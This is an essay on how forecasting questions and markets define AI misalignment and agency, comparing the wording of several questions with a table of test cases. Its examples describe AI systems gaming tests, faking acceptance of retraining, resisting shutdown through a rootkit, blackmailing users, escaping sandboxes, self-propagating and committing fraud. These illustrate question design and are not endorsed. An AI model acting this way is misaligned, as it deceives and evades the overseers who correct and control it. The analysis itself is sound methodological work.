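# Wording misalignment in forecasting questions and detecting when forecasters mean different things by it

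## Forecasting questions, misalignment and two kinds of disagreement

A forecasting question asks for the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Researchers, governments and websites have put thousands of these questions to experts and the public, at first mostly about elections, wars and prices and more recently about artificial intelligence. Some of the AI questions concern misalignment, which means roughly that an AI system pursues something the people in charge of it did not intend. Forecasters estimate the probability that such a system will cause some great harm, and their answers differ by orders of magnitude. Some of that difference is disagreement about the future, but some may come from the wording. Two forecasters who understand "misaligned" differently are estimating the probabilities of different events, and readers cannot tell this from the two numbers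 alone.

People adopted numerical forecasts to avoid vagueness. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, which makes it very hard to show that the speaker was wrong. A percentage makes the probability precise, but the description of the event can still be vague.

### How a forecasting question works

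Forecasters usually see a short question text first, often a single sentence. It comes with a deadline and resolution criteria, the written rules that fix which events make the question resolve yes or no. A resolver, which can be a person, panel or source, decides how the question resolved. Metaculus is an online platform that collects forecasts from the public and scores them. Its *FAQ*, which sets out the house rules, likens resolution criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept by taking part. It defines "before 2010" as before midnight, Universal Time, on January 1, 2010. Background material is there for information, and the criteria override it wherever the two conflict. The *FAQ* gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and prefers one about the score the country will get in the Freedom in the World report for 2050.

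After the question resolves, the organizers score the forecasts, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

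The formula assumes a single agreed outcome. If the criteria leave open what counts, *q* becomes the probability that the resolver will say yes, rather than the probability of the event the forecaster has in mind. Metaculus says that two diligent readers may reasonably interpret a question differently, and that one of them will then probably get a poor score through no fault of their own.

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organizers rank them by score. The best-known example began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, gave five research teams more than 200 questions on matters such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project won. Each year it moved the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues report that these "superforecasters"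 did not slide back toward the average the following year. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped to found, now runs tournaments and surveys in which superforecasters and subject experts estimate large risks, including AI.

In a prediction market, participants buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Manifold is a prediction market site where users trade mainly in play money on questions that any user can write. Metaculus users enter probabilities directly instead of trading, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

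Survey questions are looser. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents to an expert survey typically get a sentence or two and a box for a number, often with no resolution criteria, no resolver and no scoring. An ordinary opinion poll can do without these, because there is no right answer to how worried someone is about the environment. Expert surveys on AI risk are about a matter of fact, but their wording is as loose as a poll's, so respondents have to supply the missing definitions themselves.

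The contrast between tournaments and surveys is weaker when the deadline is far off. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) observe that the questions policymakers most care about may take decades to resolve rigorously, and they expect forecasters who must wait ten or twenty years for a result to feel less accountable for accuracy. If the event is human extinction, no forecaster would survive to be rewarded for predicting it. For such questions, resolution criteria are useful mainly because they get everyone to count the same events. A survey could include such criteria for the same benefit, but the questionnaire would be longer.

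### Misalignment and agency

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues or optimizes something other than what the relevant people intended. A simple example would be a cleaning robot that was meant to tidy rooms but learned to keep the dirt out of its camera's view. Agency means acting toward goals of one's own. Question writers seldom use the word "agency" and instead write that an AI acts "autonomously", "attempts" something or has gone "rogue".

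To use either idea in a forecasting question, the writer has to operationalize it, that is, turn it into conditions an observer could check. This is hard because nobody can observe a goal or an intention directly. Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers deletes all the backups. The deletion is on record, but the record may not show whether the agent was trying to free disk space regardless of the consequences, misread an instruction, malfunctioned, or did exactly what a disgruntled employee had told it to do. Only some of these explanations would count as misalignment.

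Forecasters of world politics met this problem earlier. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers want to know about Putin's geopolitical intentions or the stability of the eurozone, but a tournament cannot use such questions as they stand. A question about Spanish bond yields is easy to resolve, but its answer is weak evidence about the eurozone. Tetlock proposed asking a cluster of small, checkable questions instead, which for Chinese aggressiveness would cover defense spending, a clash with Japan around disputed islands, and interference with US naval forces. Margaret Levi, a participant in the class, objected that these events might have separate causes and not amount to a more aggressive China. Tetlock agreed that this was possible and claimed only that the answers would shift the odds in a debate. The same method could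 be used for AI, and Levi's objection would apply there too. A dozen recorded incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions would be evidence about misalignment, but someone would still have to judge what they show together.

A sample tree of linked forecasts by Karger and colleagues shows the difference in precision. It starts with whether AI will score above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a set of programming problems. It ends with "AI causes existential catastrophe by 2070", to which they give illustrative probabilities between 1% and 20%, depending on the branch. Anyone could look up the test score, but neither "existential catastrophe" nor "causes" is defined.

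Even if forecasters knew an AI system's goals perfectly, someone would still have to decide whose intentions count. Suppose a firm orders an AI system to help defraud its customers, and the system complies. It is doing what its user wants, but not what the customers want, and not what the developer wants if the developer had forbidden fraud. Whether the system is misaligned depends on which of these people the question writer had in mind. If the question uses the word "misaligned" without specifying whose intentions count, each forecaster has to choose.

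### Ambiguous questions and wrongly targeted ones

An undefined term and a badly defined one can both spoil a forecasting question, but they affect the forecasts differently.

Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, gives a 2016 bet as an example of an ambiguous question, one where it is unclear how the question should resolve. The proposition was that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. As the date approached, nobody was certain what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" covered. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away. The parties brought in an arbiter, who remained uncertain about the ruling after making it.

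A question can also be clear but measure the wrong thing. Traders on the exchange Tradesports bet on whether North Korea would launch a test missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. The department declined to comment on what it regarded as a matter of national security, so the contract resolved no. Gil calls such questions "misaligned", but the term "wrongly targeted" avoids confusion with misaligned AI.

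In the missile case, the traders lost money by their mistake, but their forecasts were still useful to anyone who wanted to know about missiles, because they had apparently assumed that confirmation would follow a launch. Readers can be misled when forecasters instead anticipate that an event may happen without meeting the question's conditions. For example, a question might count an AI disaster as misalignment only if a national government declares it so in writing within a year. That wording leaves little to dispute. But a forecaster who fully expects the disaster may still answer 2% because governments rarely make such declarations, and a reader who takes the 2% as an estimate of the danger will be badly misled.

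These remedies conflict to some extent. Tight rules leave less room for argument but make it more likely that a question's literal wording will diverge from its intent. Looser rules with a trusted arbiter reduce that risk but leave more room for argument, and forecasters must then guess what the arbiter will think.

Metaculus classifies the failures differently, using two labels. Staff resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when the state of the world is unclear, as when they could not establish whether enough Russian troops had entered Kyiv in early 2022. They resolve it as "Annulled" when the state of the world is clear but the question is poorly defined. This label fits a question about when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, since researchers define ignition differently for different methods. An event involving a supposedly misaligned AI could qualify for either label or both.

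Even careful writers fairly often produce questions that have to be annulled, on subjects much easier than misalignment. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They also had AI agents write and filter 1,499 questions. An expert checked 100 of these and found 3 that needed annulment, in each case because a data source was unavailable or did not publish the required figures. The questions covered subjects such as regulation, court cases, markets and hurricanes, and none required working out what an AI was trying to do.

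### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a quick check for ambiguity. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact and consider whether that person could resolve the question without asking what the writer meant. The check goes back at least to the 1970s, when the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute interviewed experts to turn their judgment into probabilities. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975) described the group's interviewing practice in a journal article, *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*. The test itself appears in Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, the earliest version of which dates from 1973. Their example is "the price of wheat in 1980". The clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or selling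 price. The clairvoyant could give the closing price of 10,000 bushels on June 30, 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange without asking any of this.

In *Decision Analysis*, Howard (1988) describes what he calls the clarity test, which uses a clairvoyant with access to all future newspapers and the readings of all physical devices. In his later teaching, the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge of every event and measurable quantity, but no judgment.

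In a question about misalignment, the important part is a judgment that the clairvoyant can't make from facts alone. Suppose the question is whether a misaligned AI will kill a million people before 2040. The clairvoyant knows the death toll, the training records, every instruction anyone typed and every computation inside the machine. She must still ask whose intentions count, and whether an AI that carried out a badly phrased order to the letter was pursuing something unintended. The question fails the test until its writer answers both.

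A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still cause problems. The North Korean contract passes, since a clairvoyant would know whether the Department of Defense was going to confirm the launch. A question might also define misalignment by the goals encoded in a system's internal computations. If there is a fact of the matter about those goals, a clairvoyant would know it, but a panel working from incident reports may have no way to find out. Tetlock's stricter version of the test addresses part of this problem by requiring that people be able to resolve a tournament question with complete clarity within a set time.

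### Definitional and substantive spread

Two people might assign the same probability to every scenario for the next fifty years and still report different risks from misaligned AI. One of their scenarios is a coup in which officers seize power with the help of an AI system that obeys them throughout. The first person counts this as misalignment, because neither the system's developer nor the public intended any such use. The second does not, because the AI did what its users told it to do, so the first reports a higher risk. Debating the pace of AI progress or the reliability of safety methods would not close the gap, because they already agree about both.

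This kind of gap is definitional spread, the part of the difference between forecasts that arises because forecasters count different events. Substantive spread is the part that remains when they all count the same events. In practice the two are mixed, and a list of forecasts is not enough to measure them separately. Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. If the person with the narrow definition thinks rogue AI systems are much more likely than the other person does, the two may give the same forecast and believe they agree.

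Clear criteria reduce definitional spread only as far as forecasters follow them. Tetlock recalled a tournament question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views treated it as a question about whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The better superforecasters listed the ways polonium could have got into the body, of which assassination was only one, and gave higher probabilities. The investigators found evidence of polonium.

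## Writing the condition that the AI was misaligned

A question about misaligned AI has to distinguish harm that an AI system caused while pursuing something unintended from accidents, crimes and ordinary breakdowns that merely involved an AI. Question writers have tried to do this in at least seven ways, by referring to the developers' intentions, the system's instructions, its training, a list of suspicious behaviors, the later opinion of the people who put the AI in charge, human needs in general, or somebody else's argument about the problem. These wordings pick out different events, even though they read like paraphrases.

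### Contrary to the developers' intentions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed a definition of this kind at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Two of the six premises in its argument concern systems that seek power in unintended ways "because of problems with their objectives". Carlsmith first put the probability at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

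Carlsmith counts behavior as misaligned only if the designers did not intend it and it comes from what the system is trying to do, not from lack of skill. Suppose an AI built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a price. The designers did not intend the loss, but the AI was trying to make money, as intended, so Carlsmith does not call its behavior misaligned. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

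A resolver would need evidence on both conditions, and Carlsmith acknowledges that neither is precise. He has no rigorous way to tell behavior caused by a system's objectives from behavior caused by other faults, and he doubts that the distinction is always deep or easy to draw. Intention is also hard to define. A designer may deploy a system believing that it will probably seek power but not wanting it to. Carlsmith counts the power-seeking as unintended but concedes that this choice "isn't particularly principled". Replacing "unintended" with "unforeseen" would not work, because the designers of the Go program AlphaGo did not foresee all its moves but still intended it to play well. Designers may also have no intentions about situations they never considered, such as how a robot should react to an asteroid impact. "Unwanted" would cover those situations, but it would also cover every shortfall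 in ability. Carlsmith leaves the notion vague and assumes that lying, stealing, harming people and resisting shutdown are generally unintended. That is adequate for an essay in which one person defines the terms and estimates the probabilities, but it would not help a resolver much with a disputed case.

Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is a market on whether such an incident will cause over $100 million in damages in 2026. According to a note at the top, an AI generated the description. An AI counts as out of control if it does things "not intended by its developers", if it escapes human oversight, or if it acts autonomously and does harm. The description has no counterpart to Carlsmith's condition about objectives, so a payment system that sent over $100 million to the wrong accounts by mistake would seem to qualify.

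The market narrows this definition by resolving no if the system was "operating as designed (even if harmful)" or if people misused it. But a badly designed system can operate as designed and still do what nobody intended, so it fits both the definition and the first exclusion. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, raise a similar problem because the background text lists them among the things that fall short of "true loss of control", even though no developer intends them. On Metaculus the criteria would override the background, but traders in this market have to guess which passage the resolver will follow.

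The market's listed sources are two incident databases, regulatory filings, court documents, financial disclosures and major news outlets. The databases will not establish what a developer intended. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. The other database, a tracker at MIT, uses a language model to classify reports from the first, so it does not provide independent evidence. Court documents could reveal more, but the incident must be publicly documented by December 31, 2026, and few lawsuits move that fast.

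The probability on Manifold was 22% on April 19, 2026, with 23 traders, and 25% by May 9, with 26 traders. One trader commented that it was hard to imagine a $100 million incident without an AI autonomous enough to root itself permanently in unsecured servers. That trader was evidently picturing an escape, a much rarer event than the rules require.

Writers who refer to intention also have to specify whose intention counts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) has 75 questions based on interviews with 24 people, mostly AI experts, about events that would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Three of the questions refer to the intentions of different people. The first, about deception, requires an action "unintended by its designers". The second, about accidental damage, uses the phrase "unintended by the groups that designed or deployed the AI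 systems". The third, about the deaths of more than a million people, requires a panel to find that whoever had at least nominal control over the AI's decisions did not intend the deaths. Suppose a government buys a targeting system and uses it to massacre civilians, which the manufacturer never intended. The deaths would be unintended under the first wording but not under the third. Under the second, it is unclear whether one group's lack of intention is enough.

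### Without instructions

Instructions are easier to check than intentions because they are usually written down. The title of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI system scam someone* ends with "without being given explicit instructions to do so?" Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* reproduces that question's full criteria in a market that resolves the same way. Under these criteria, the AI must intentionally cheat a person out of money or property worth at least $500, outside any safety test, and it "must be confirmed" that nobody explicitly instructed it to scam or otherwise break the law.

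The resolver would need the user's prompts, the operator's standing instructions and any later messages to establish that no one told the AI to run the scam. This is hard if the victim lost the money to an anonymous bot. The operator may be the only person who has the records, and an operator who ordered the scam has a strong incentive to blame the AI. The resolver also needs evidence of intent, such as logs of the model's written reasoning or an unambiguous pattern of behavior, because confusion and accidental bad advice do not meet the condition.

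The question can resolve yes when the system commits fraud, even if a user told it to make $1,000 quickly, "WHATEVER IT TAKES". Another clause requires the scam to be the AI's own idea and excludes any scam that a human intended. These clauses conflict if the user hoped for fraud but deliberately didn't mention it.

The condition also leaves a gap for behavior learned in training. A company could train a sales agent on transcripts of successful cons without ever instructing it to cheat anyone. The clause about the AI's own idea would presumably exclude this case if the company did it on purpose, but the case would count as misalignment if the company bought the transcripts in bulk and nobody read them.

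The Metaculus page had no forecasts yet on January 18, 2025. The Manifold copy stood at 60% on July 25, 2025, with nine traders.

### Not trained to cause harm

Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* refers to training instead. It resolves yes if a major AI "not trained to cause harm" causes significant harm or attempts to, and this becomes public. "Major" means close to the state of the art, which in April 2023 meant GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and possibly Bard. The market's author gives three examples that would count:

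- a computer assistant that installs a rootkit, a kind of hidden software, which will switch it back on if anyone turns it off
- a widely used chatbot whose output lets it run any code it likes on the servers that host it
- a chatbot that blackmails users with information they gave it and is able to carry out the threat

ChatGPT's occasional dumb advice does not count, even if following it would be harmful. Neither does an AI that breaks out of a real sandbox (a closed test environment) after a graduate student deliberately trained it to break out of toy ones. The author explains that the question is about "spontaneously developing harmful goals", not unexpected skill.

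That explanation rules out some cases that the main sentence would count. If a criminal talks a well-behaved model into writing malware, then an AI that nobody trained to cause harm has caused harm, and the market has no exclusion for misuse. Traders would count this case if they went by the literal words but not if they went by the author's explanation. The wording also leaves out a military drone that turns on its own side, which many people would call rogue, because its makers had trained it to cause harm.

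The author interprets "attempts" broadly, because many models have no meaningful agency. A language model that started advising people not to install security updates would count even if it had no plan. But this is also dumb advice that would be harmful to follow. Perhaps a pattern of such advice counts and an occasional lapse doesn't, but traders have to work that out for themselves.

The evidence is easy to get in ordinary cases, since a commercial lab is unlikely to have trained its chatbot to blackmail people. It is harder to interpret when training went wrong. If developers reward an agent whenever the code it writes passes the tests, and the agent sometimes cheats to pass, they have in effect trained it to cheat, though they never meant to.

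The rogue AI market stood at 89% on July 12, 2025, with 44 traders. It runs for years longer than the loss-of-control market, which stood at 25%, sets no sum for the damage, and counts mere attempts, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to the definition.

### A list of behaviors

A writer can also leave out intentions, instructions and training, and list things that a misaligned AI would be expected to do. One of the experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed named, as a warning sign, conflicts that cause people to shut an AI system down. The resulting question resolves yes if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million, after it has shown at least one of these "power-seeking behaviors":

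- requisitioning a large amount of computing resources
- opening or taking control of a bank account or crypto wallet
- attempting to manipulate humans into acting on its behalf
- infiltrating the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquiring, seizing or interfering with weapons
- propagating itself, or circumventing attempts by developers or users to curtail it
- hacking

Each item includes the word "autonomously". Apart from that word, a resolver could settle the items using server logs, bank records and the shutdown announcement, without having to determine what anyone wanted.

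The criteria require only that the shutdown come after the behavior, so innocent events can qualify. For example, a security company might run an agent that hacks its clients' networks with their permission, then retire it two years later because a newer model is cheaper. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* has "due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior" in its title, but the text underneath still uses "after". That market was at 66% on May 17, 2025, with eight traders.

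The list also misses many cases. It would not cover an AI that falsifies safety research, a misaligned system that its developers keep running because it earns too much money to shut down, or a misaligned system that nobody catches.

Forecasters still found the question useful. The researchers measured how much the answer to each question was expected to shift superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, as a share of the largest possible shift. The power-seeking question scored 1.59%, while the best of ten popular questions from existing platforms scored 0.28%. The superforecasters were presumably thinking of an alarming shutdown rather than the retirement of an old model.

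Turning an idea into checkable events can remove misalignment from the question. Another interviewee described "warning shots of misaligned AI", in which deceptive systems caused deaths or serious costs and nobody knew what to do about it. The resulting question requires two AI-caused events, at least two years apart, that each kill 200 people or do $2 billion in damage. Two factory accidents caused by AI could meet these conditions without any misalignment. Another interviewee proposed misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, but the researchers did not write a question on it because it was too similar to another prompt. If they meant the prompt behind the power-seeking list, they were treating that list as a substitute for Carlsmith's definition, although it contains neither of his two conditions.

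### A later verdict

None of these wordings works well when people hand over power on purpose. Suppose a government appoints AI systems to run the country, and the systems turn out to have aims the government would never have accepted. The government intended the handover and gave the instruction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* concedes that its definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Responding to the report, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a test for whether AIs in control count as misaligned. They do if nobody meant them to be humanity's successors, or if some group did mean this but would think afterwards that better-aligned AIs, or keeping control, would have been much better.

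A handover that goes well therefore doesn't count. Greenblatt's own estimates also leave out takeovers in which the AI turns out to be reasonable. Talking with his colleague Buck Shlegeris on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he put the probability of misaligned AI takeover at about 35%, and that of all catastrophic outcomes, including power grabs by people, at about 50%.

The verdict may be hard to get, because the people who appointed the AIs may be dead or the AIs may have talked them into approving. Greenblatt's wording is about what they *would* think, so a resolver could disregard an approval that the AIs had manufactured, but would then have to guess what those people would think if they were better informed. The question would also need a date, since a group may be delighted after a year and horrified after ten. The test also counts only the appointers' opinion, so if a junta's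 AI oppressed everyone else just as the junta had hoped, the AI would not count as misaligned.

A panel of outsiders avoids some of this. In a question about whether aligned general AI will exist by 2070, McCaslin and colleagues rely partly on a survey of leading safety researchers. A system passes the survey if the median respondent is at least 75% confident that it is truly, not deceptively, aligned, and fewer than 10% of respondents are less than 50% confident. Such a survey is feasible, but it measures what researchers believe, so a system that deceived them well would pass.

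### Contrary to human needs

Many definitions do not mention developers or users. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, has a glossary that defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems "reliably pursue human values and interests". Writers can easily shift from a narrower definition to this one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premise about unintended power-seeking as the claim that some AI systems will develop goals "misaligned with human goals", though it notes that its claims and his are not identical. When the designers want something harmful, an AI's goals can be misaligned with human goals without its behavior being unintended.

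The forecasting company FutureSearch asks in *Will AI fall significantly out of alignment with human needs and goals* whether AI will do measurable, systemic damage to society in this way between 2026 and 2046. Its forecast is 59%. FutureSearch attributes the high starting point to an "unusually expansive definition of misalignment", which includes the pursuit of proxy metrics, concentration of power, democratic erosion and deliberate misuse at scale. Mass fraud by criminals using an obedient model would therefore count towards the probability of misalignment.

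The resolution rules have the opposite effect. They require that the harm be directly attributable to misalignment, and that researchers, governments and international bodies broadly agree that it is. The answer is also no if AI remains "broadly beneficial", so a resolver would have to weigh twenty years of medical and economic gains against the damage. Because it requires agreement, the question is wrongly targeted in the same way as the North Korean missile contract.

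One input to the 59% is a survey result about harm of any kind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. As summarized, the question has no misalignment condition. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. FutureSearch can use these figures because its definition is so wide. Under Carlsmith's definition, it would first have to exclude most of the infrastructure errors and any attack that a person ordered.

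### An argument in place of a definition

Surveys by AI Impacts asked respondents about an argument without using the word "misaligned" in the question. The argument, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is about machines that optimize badly chosen objectives. The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), included an excerpt from it. The 2023 survey instead opened with a summary, which said the problem with advanced AI is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The survey then asked whether the argument points to an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI.

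*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 41% of respondents called the alignment problem very important and 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. 57% thought it harder or much harder than other problems, compared with 33% in the earlier survey. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but respondents also read different texts, so the difference can't be attributed to a change of opinion alone.

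Quoting an argument ensures that everyone reacts to the same passage, and busy respondents don't need to learn a definition. But the questions concern importance, value and difficulty, so they never resolve. A respondent who answers "not important" may also think that the problem is real but easy, that it will never arise, or that Russell described it badly, and the answer doesn't show which. His formula also covers only part of the subject, because it fits a machine that follows a bad order to the letter much better than one that ignores its orders.

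### Five cases

The differences are easier to see when each wording has to deal with the same events:

- **Cheating agent.** A company tells an agent to write a program that passes a set of tests. The agent rewrites the tests, and customers receive faulty software.
- **Tricked model.** A user posing as a bank investigator persuades a chatbot to write messages that empty pensioners' accounts.
- **Obedient coup.** Officers seize power with an AI system that follows all their orders. Its developer sold it for logistics.
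- **Recommender.** A video service wants satisfied viewers and trains its system to maximize viewing time. The system promotes videos that damage viewers' health.
- **Deceiver.** A model pretends to accept new training so that its developers will leave its goals alone.

The table applies only the misalignment condition and ignores deadlines and sums of money. In the scam question, the act in each case replaces the scam. The row for the list of behaviors assumes that the developers shut the system down afterwards. Greenblatt proposed his test only for AIs in control of the world, but the table also applies it to smaller appointments.

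| Wording | Cheating agent | Tricked model | Obedient coup | Recommender | Deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended by developers (Manifold, loss of control) | Yes | No, misuse | No, misuse | Unclear, it ran as designed | Yes |
| Unintended, because of its objectives (Carlsmith) | Yes | No, it was deceived | Unclear, depends on whose design | Probably | Yes |
| Not explicitly instructed (Manifold, copying Metaculus) | Yes | No, a human's idea | No | Probably not, no sign of intent | Yes, but not in a safety test |
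| Not trained to cause harm (Manifold, rogue AI) | Yes, if the harm is significant | Literally yes | Literally yes | Literally yes | Probably, like the rootkit |
| List of behaviors (McCaslin and colleagues) | No, unless it hacked something | Probably not | No, it was not autonomous | Probably not | Yes, it resisted curtailment |
| Later verdict of the appointers (Greenblatt) | Yes | Unclear | No, the officers are content | Depends on the company's regrets | Yes, if they find out |
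| Contrary to human needs (FutureSearch) | Yes, a proxy metric | Yes, at scale | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| "Exactly what you ask for" (Russell's argument) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

The answer in every case depends on the wording. For the coup and the tricked model, it depends mostly on whether the writer added a one-line exclusion for misuse.

The recommender is harder to settle with an extra line. The company chose viewing time as the target, and the system increased it. The system did as intended if "intended" refers to the target the developers set, but not if it refers to the satisfaction they hoped the target would bring. Russell's argument is about this gap, so a survey that quotes him makes the recommender a central case of misalignment, while the question about explicit instructions almost entirely excludes it.

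Even the deceiver, which most people who worry about misalignment would probably consider the clearest example, can be hard to classify. If the developers were retraining the model to help with fraud, its deception went against their intentions but was arguably good for everyone else. Even a market written for this kind of case can have conflicting rules. Manifold's *Will deceptive misalignment occur in any AI system before 2030?* stood at 67% on September 20, 2024, with six traders. Its rules exclude a system that still sometimes pursues one goal after its developers have retrained it toward another, but they count a system that plans deception in its written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing about how to fake the second goal and keep the first meets both descriptions.

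These differences can produce a large definitional spread. Suppose a forecaster thinks that at most one catastrophe will happen by 2050, and gives 2% to a deceptive AI, 5% to mass fraud using tricked models, 6% to a coup using an obedient system and 7% to a recommender that wrecks public health. With the same beliefs, she might answer 2% if asked about harm that nobody instructed or intended an AI to do, but would answer 20% if asked about AI out of alignment with human needs.

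### Choosing a wording

For a question about who is to blame, such as one for a regulator or an insurer, a condition based on the developers' intentions is the natural choice, provided the writer names the developers, operators or users whose intentions count. Resolving such a question requires an investigation with access to internal documents, so the condition suits events large enough to prompt one. "Not explicitly instructed" works better for small incidents in the next few years, where the prompts and logs may become public. The rogue AI wording is quick to write and easy for traders to understand, but it needs an exclusion for misuse.

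A list of behaviors is best when a question must resolve without dispute, though the power-seeking list would be much better with "because of" instead of "after". A later verdict suits surveys about the distant future, where nobody expects a payout and respondents can imagine an ideal judge. A condition about human needs in general is too broad for a question about misalignment. A writer who wants to know about all serious harm from AI would do better to drop the condition and ask about deaths and damage. A quoted argument is suitable for measuring attitudes, but not probabilities.

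A question writer who wants to estimate the probability of harm from AI systems with aims of their own could combine Carlsmith's condition about objectives with the condition about instructions. A draft might require that no developer, operator or user instructed or intended the harmful act, and that a named panel find it more likely than not that the act served an aim the system was pursuing and did not result from a mistake about the facts. This would count the cheating agent and the deceiver, and exclude the tricked model and the coup. The recommender would remain in doubt because people disagree about whether such a system pursues an aim, so the writer would have to state in the criteria whether recommender systems count.

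## Saying when an AI acted on its own and caused the harm

After settling what "misaligned" means, a question writer still has to separate what an AI did from what a person did with one. Writers can do this mostly with two clauses. The agency clause covers whether the system acted toward goals of its own, and the causal clause covers whether its action caused the harm. Writers often combine both in a phrase like "a rogue AI causes", but an event can satisfy one clause without satisfying the other. For example, an AI that runs a power grid can black out a country because it misread a sensor, even if it had no goal that its operators didn't share. An AI that plots against its developers may do no damage if they catch it in time.

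### Intention, attempts and autonomy

Suppose the owner of a small travel agency tells an AI agent to bring in as much money as it can by the end of the month, and gives it an email account and a way to take payments. The agent sells forty people holiday flats that do not exist, at $800 each. The owner never mentioned or considered fraud. In one version, the agent's written reasoning contains a plan to invent the flats, while in the other, the agent works from a corrupted list and treats the flats as real.

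The Metaculus scam question, which Manifold reproduces, assumes that an AI has mental states. It defines a scam as "intentionally using deception, tricks, or other dishonest means" to take someone's money or property, and the resolver has to judge the AI's apparent intent "roughly as one would judge for a human scammer". The AI must choose the dishonest means, but the goal can be entirely the user's. The planned fraud would count, because each victim lost more than $500 and a broad order to make money does not disqualify the case. The corrupted list would not count, because nobody meant to deceive anyone. Tricking someone into donating to a charity by promising something the AI does not intend to give would also count, because the AI doesn't have to keep the money.

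It is hard to judge an AI as one would judge a human scammer. Investigators can look for evidence of a human suspect's motive, such as debts or a second bank account. The travel agency's AI has neither, but a resolver could check whether it invented new excuses for each customer who complained.

The rogue AI market on Manifold mostly leaves out mental states, because its author thought that many models lack "meaningful agency". It counts attempts as well as actual harm, which matters if the payment company blocks all forty payments. Both versions of the scam question would then resolve no, because no one lost anything. In the rogue AI market, the planned fraud would still count as an attempt (if $32,000 is significant harm), and the corrupted list might count too.

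The author gave this reason in 2023, and it is somewhat weaker now. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports that a UN scientific panel drew a lesson from a July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that agents with a seemingly benign task can set themselves dangerous sub-goals and try to hide what they did.

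Other questions depend on "autonomously" or "independently" alone. Metaculus' *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause*, a proposed question that was awaiting a moderator's approval, asks about at least 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million deaths before 2050. "Autonomously" can mean at least three things there:

- No person supervised each step.
- No person asked for the harmful act.
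- The system was pursuing a goal that no person had given it.

The travel agency's AI acted autonomously in the first two senses but not in the third, because the owner wanted the money. If she had ordered the fraud and then gone on holiday for a week, the AI would have acted autonomously only in the first sense. A forecaster using the first sense would count almost anything a capable agent does as autonomous, including crimes that its user ordered.

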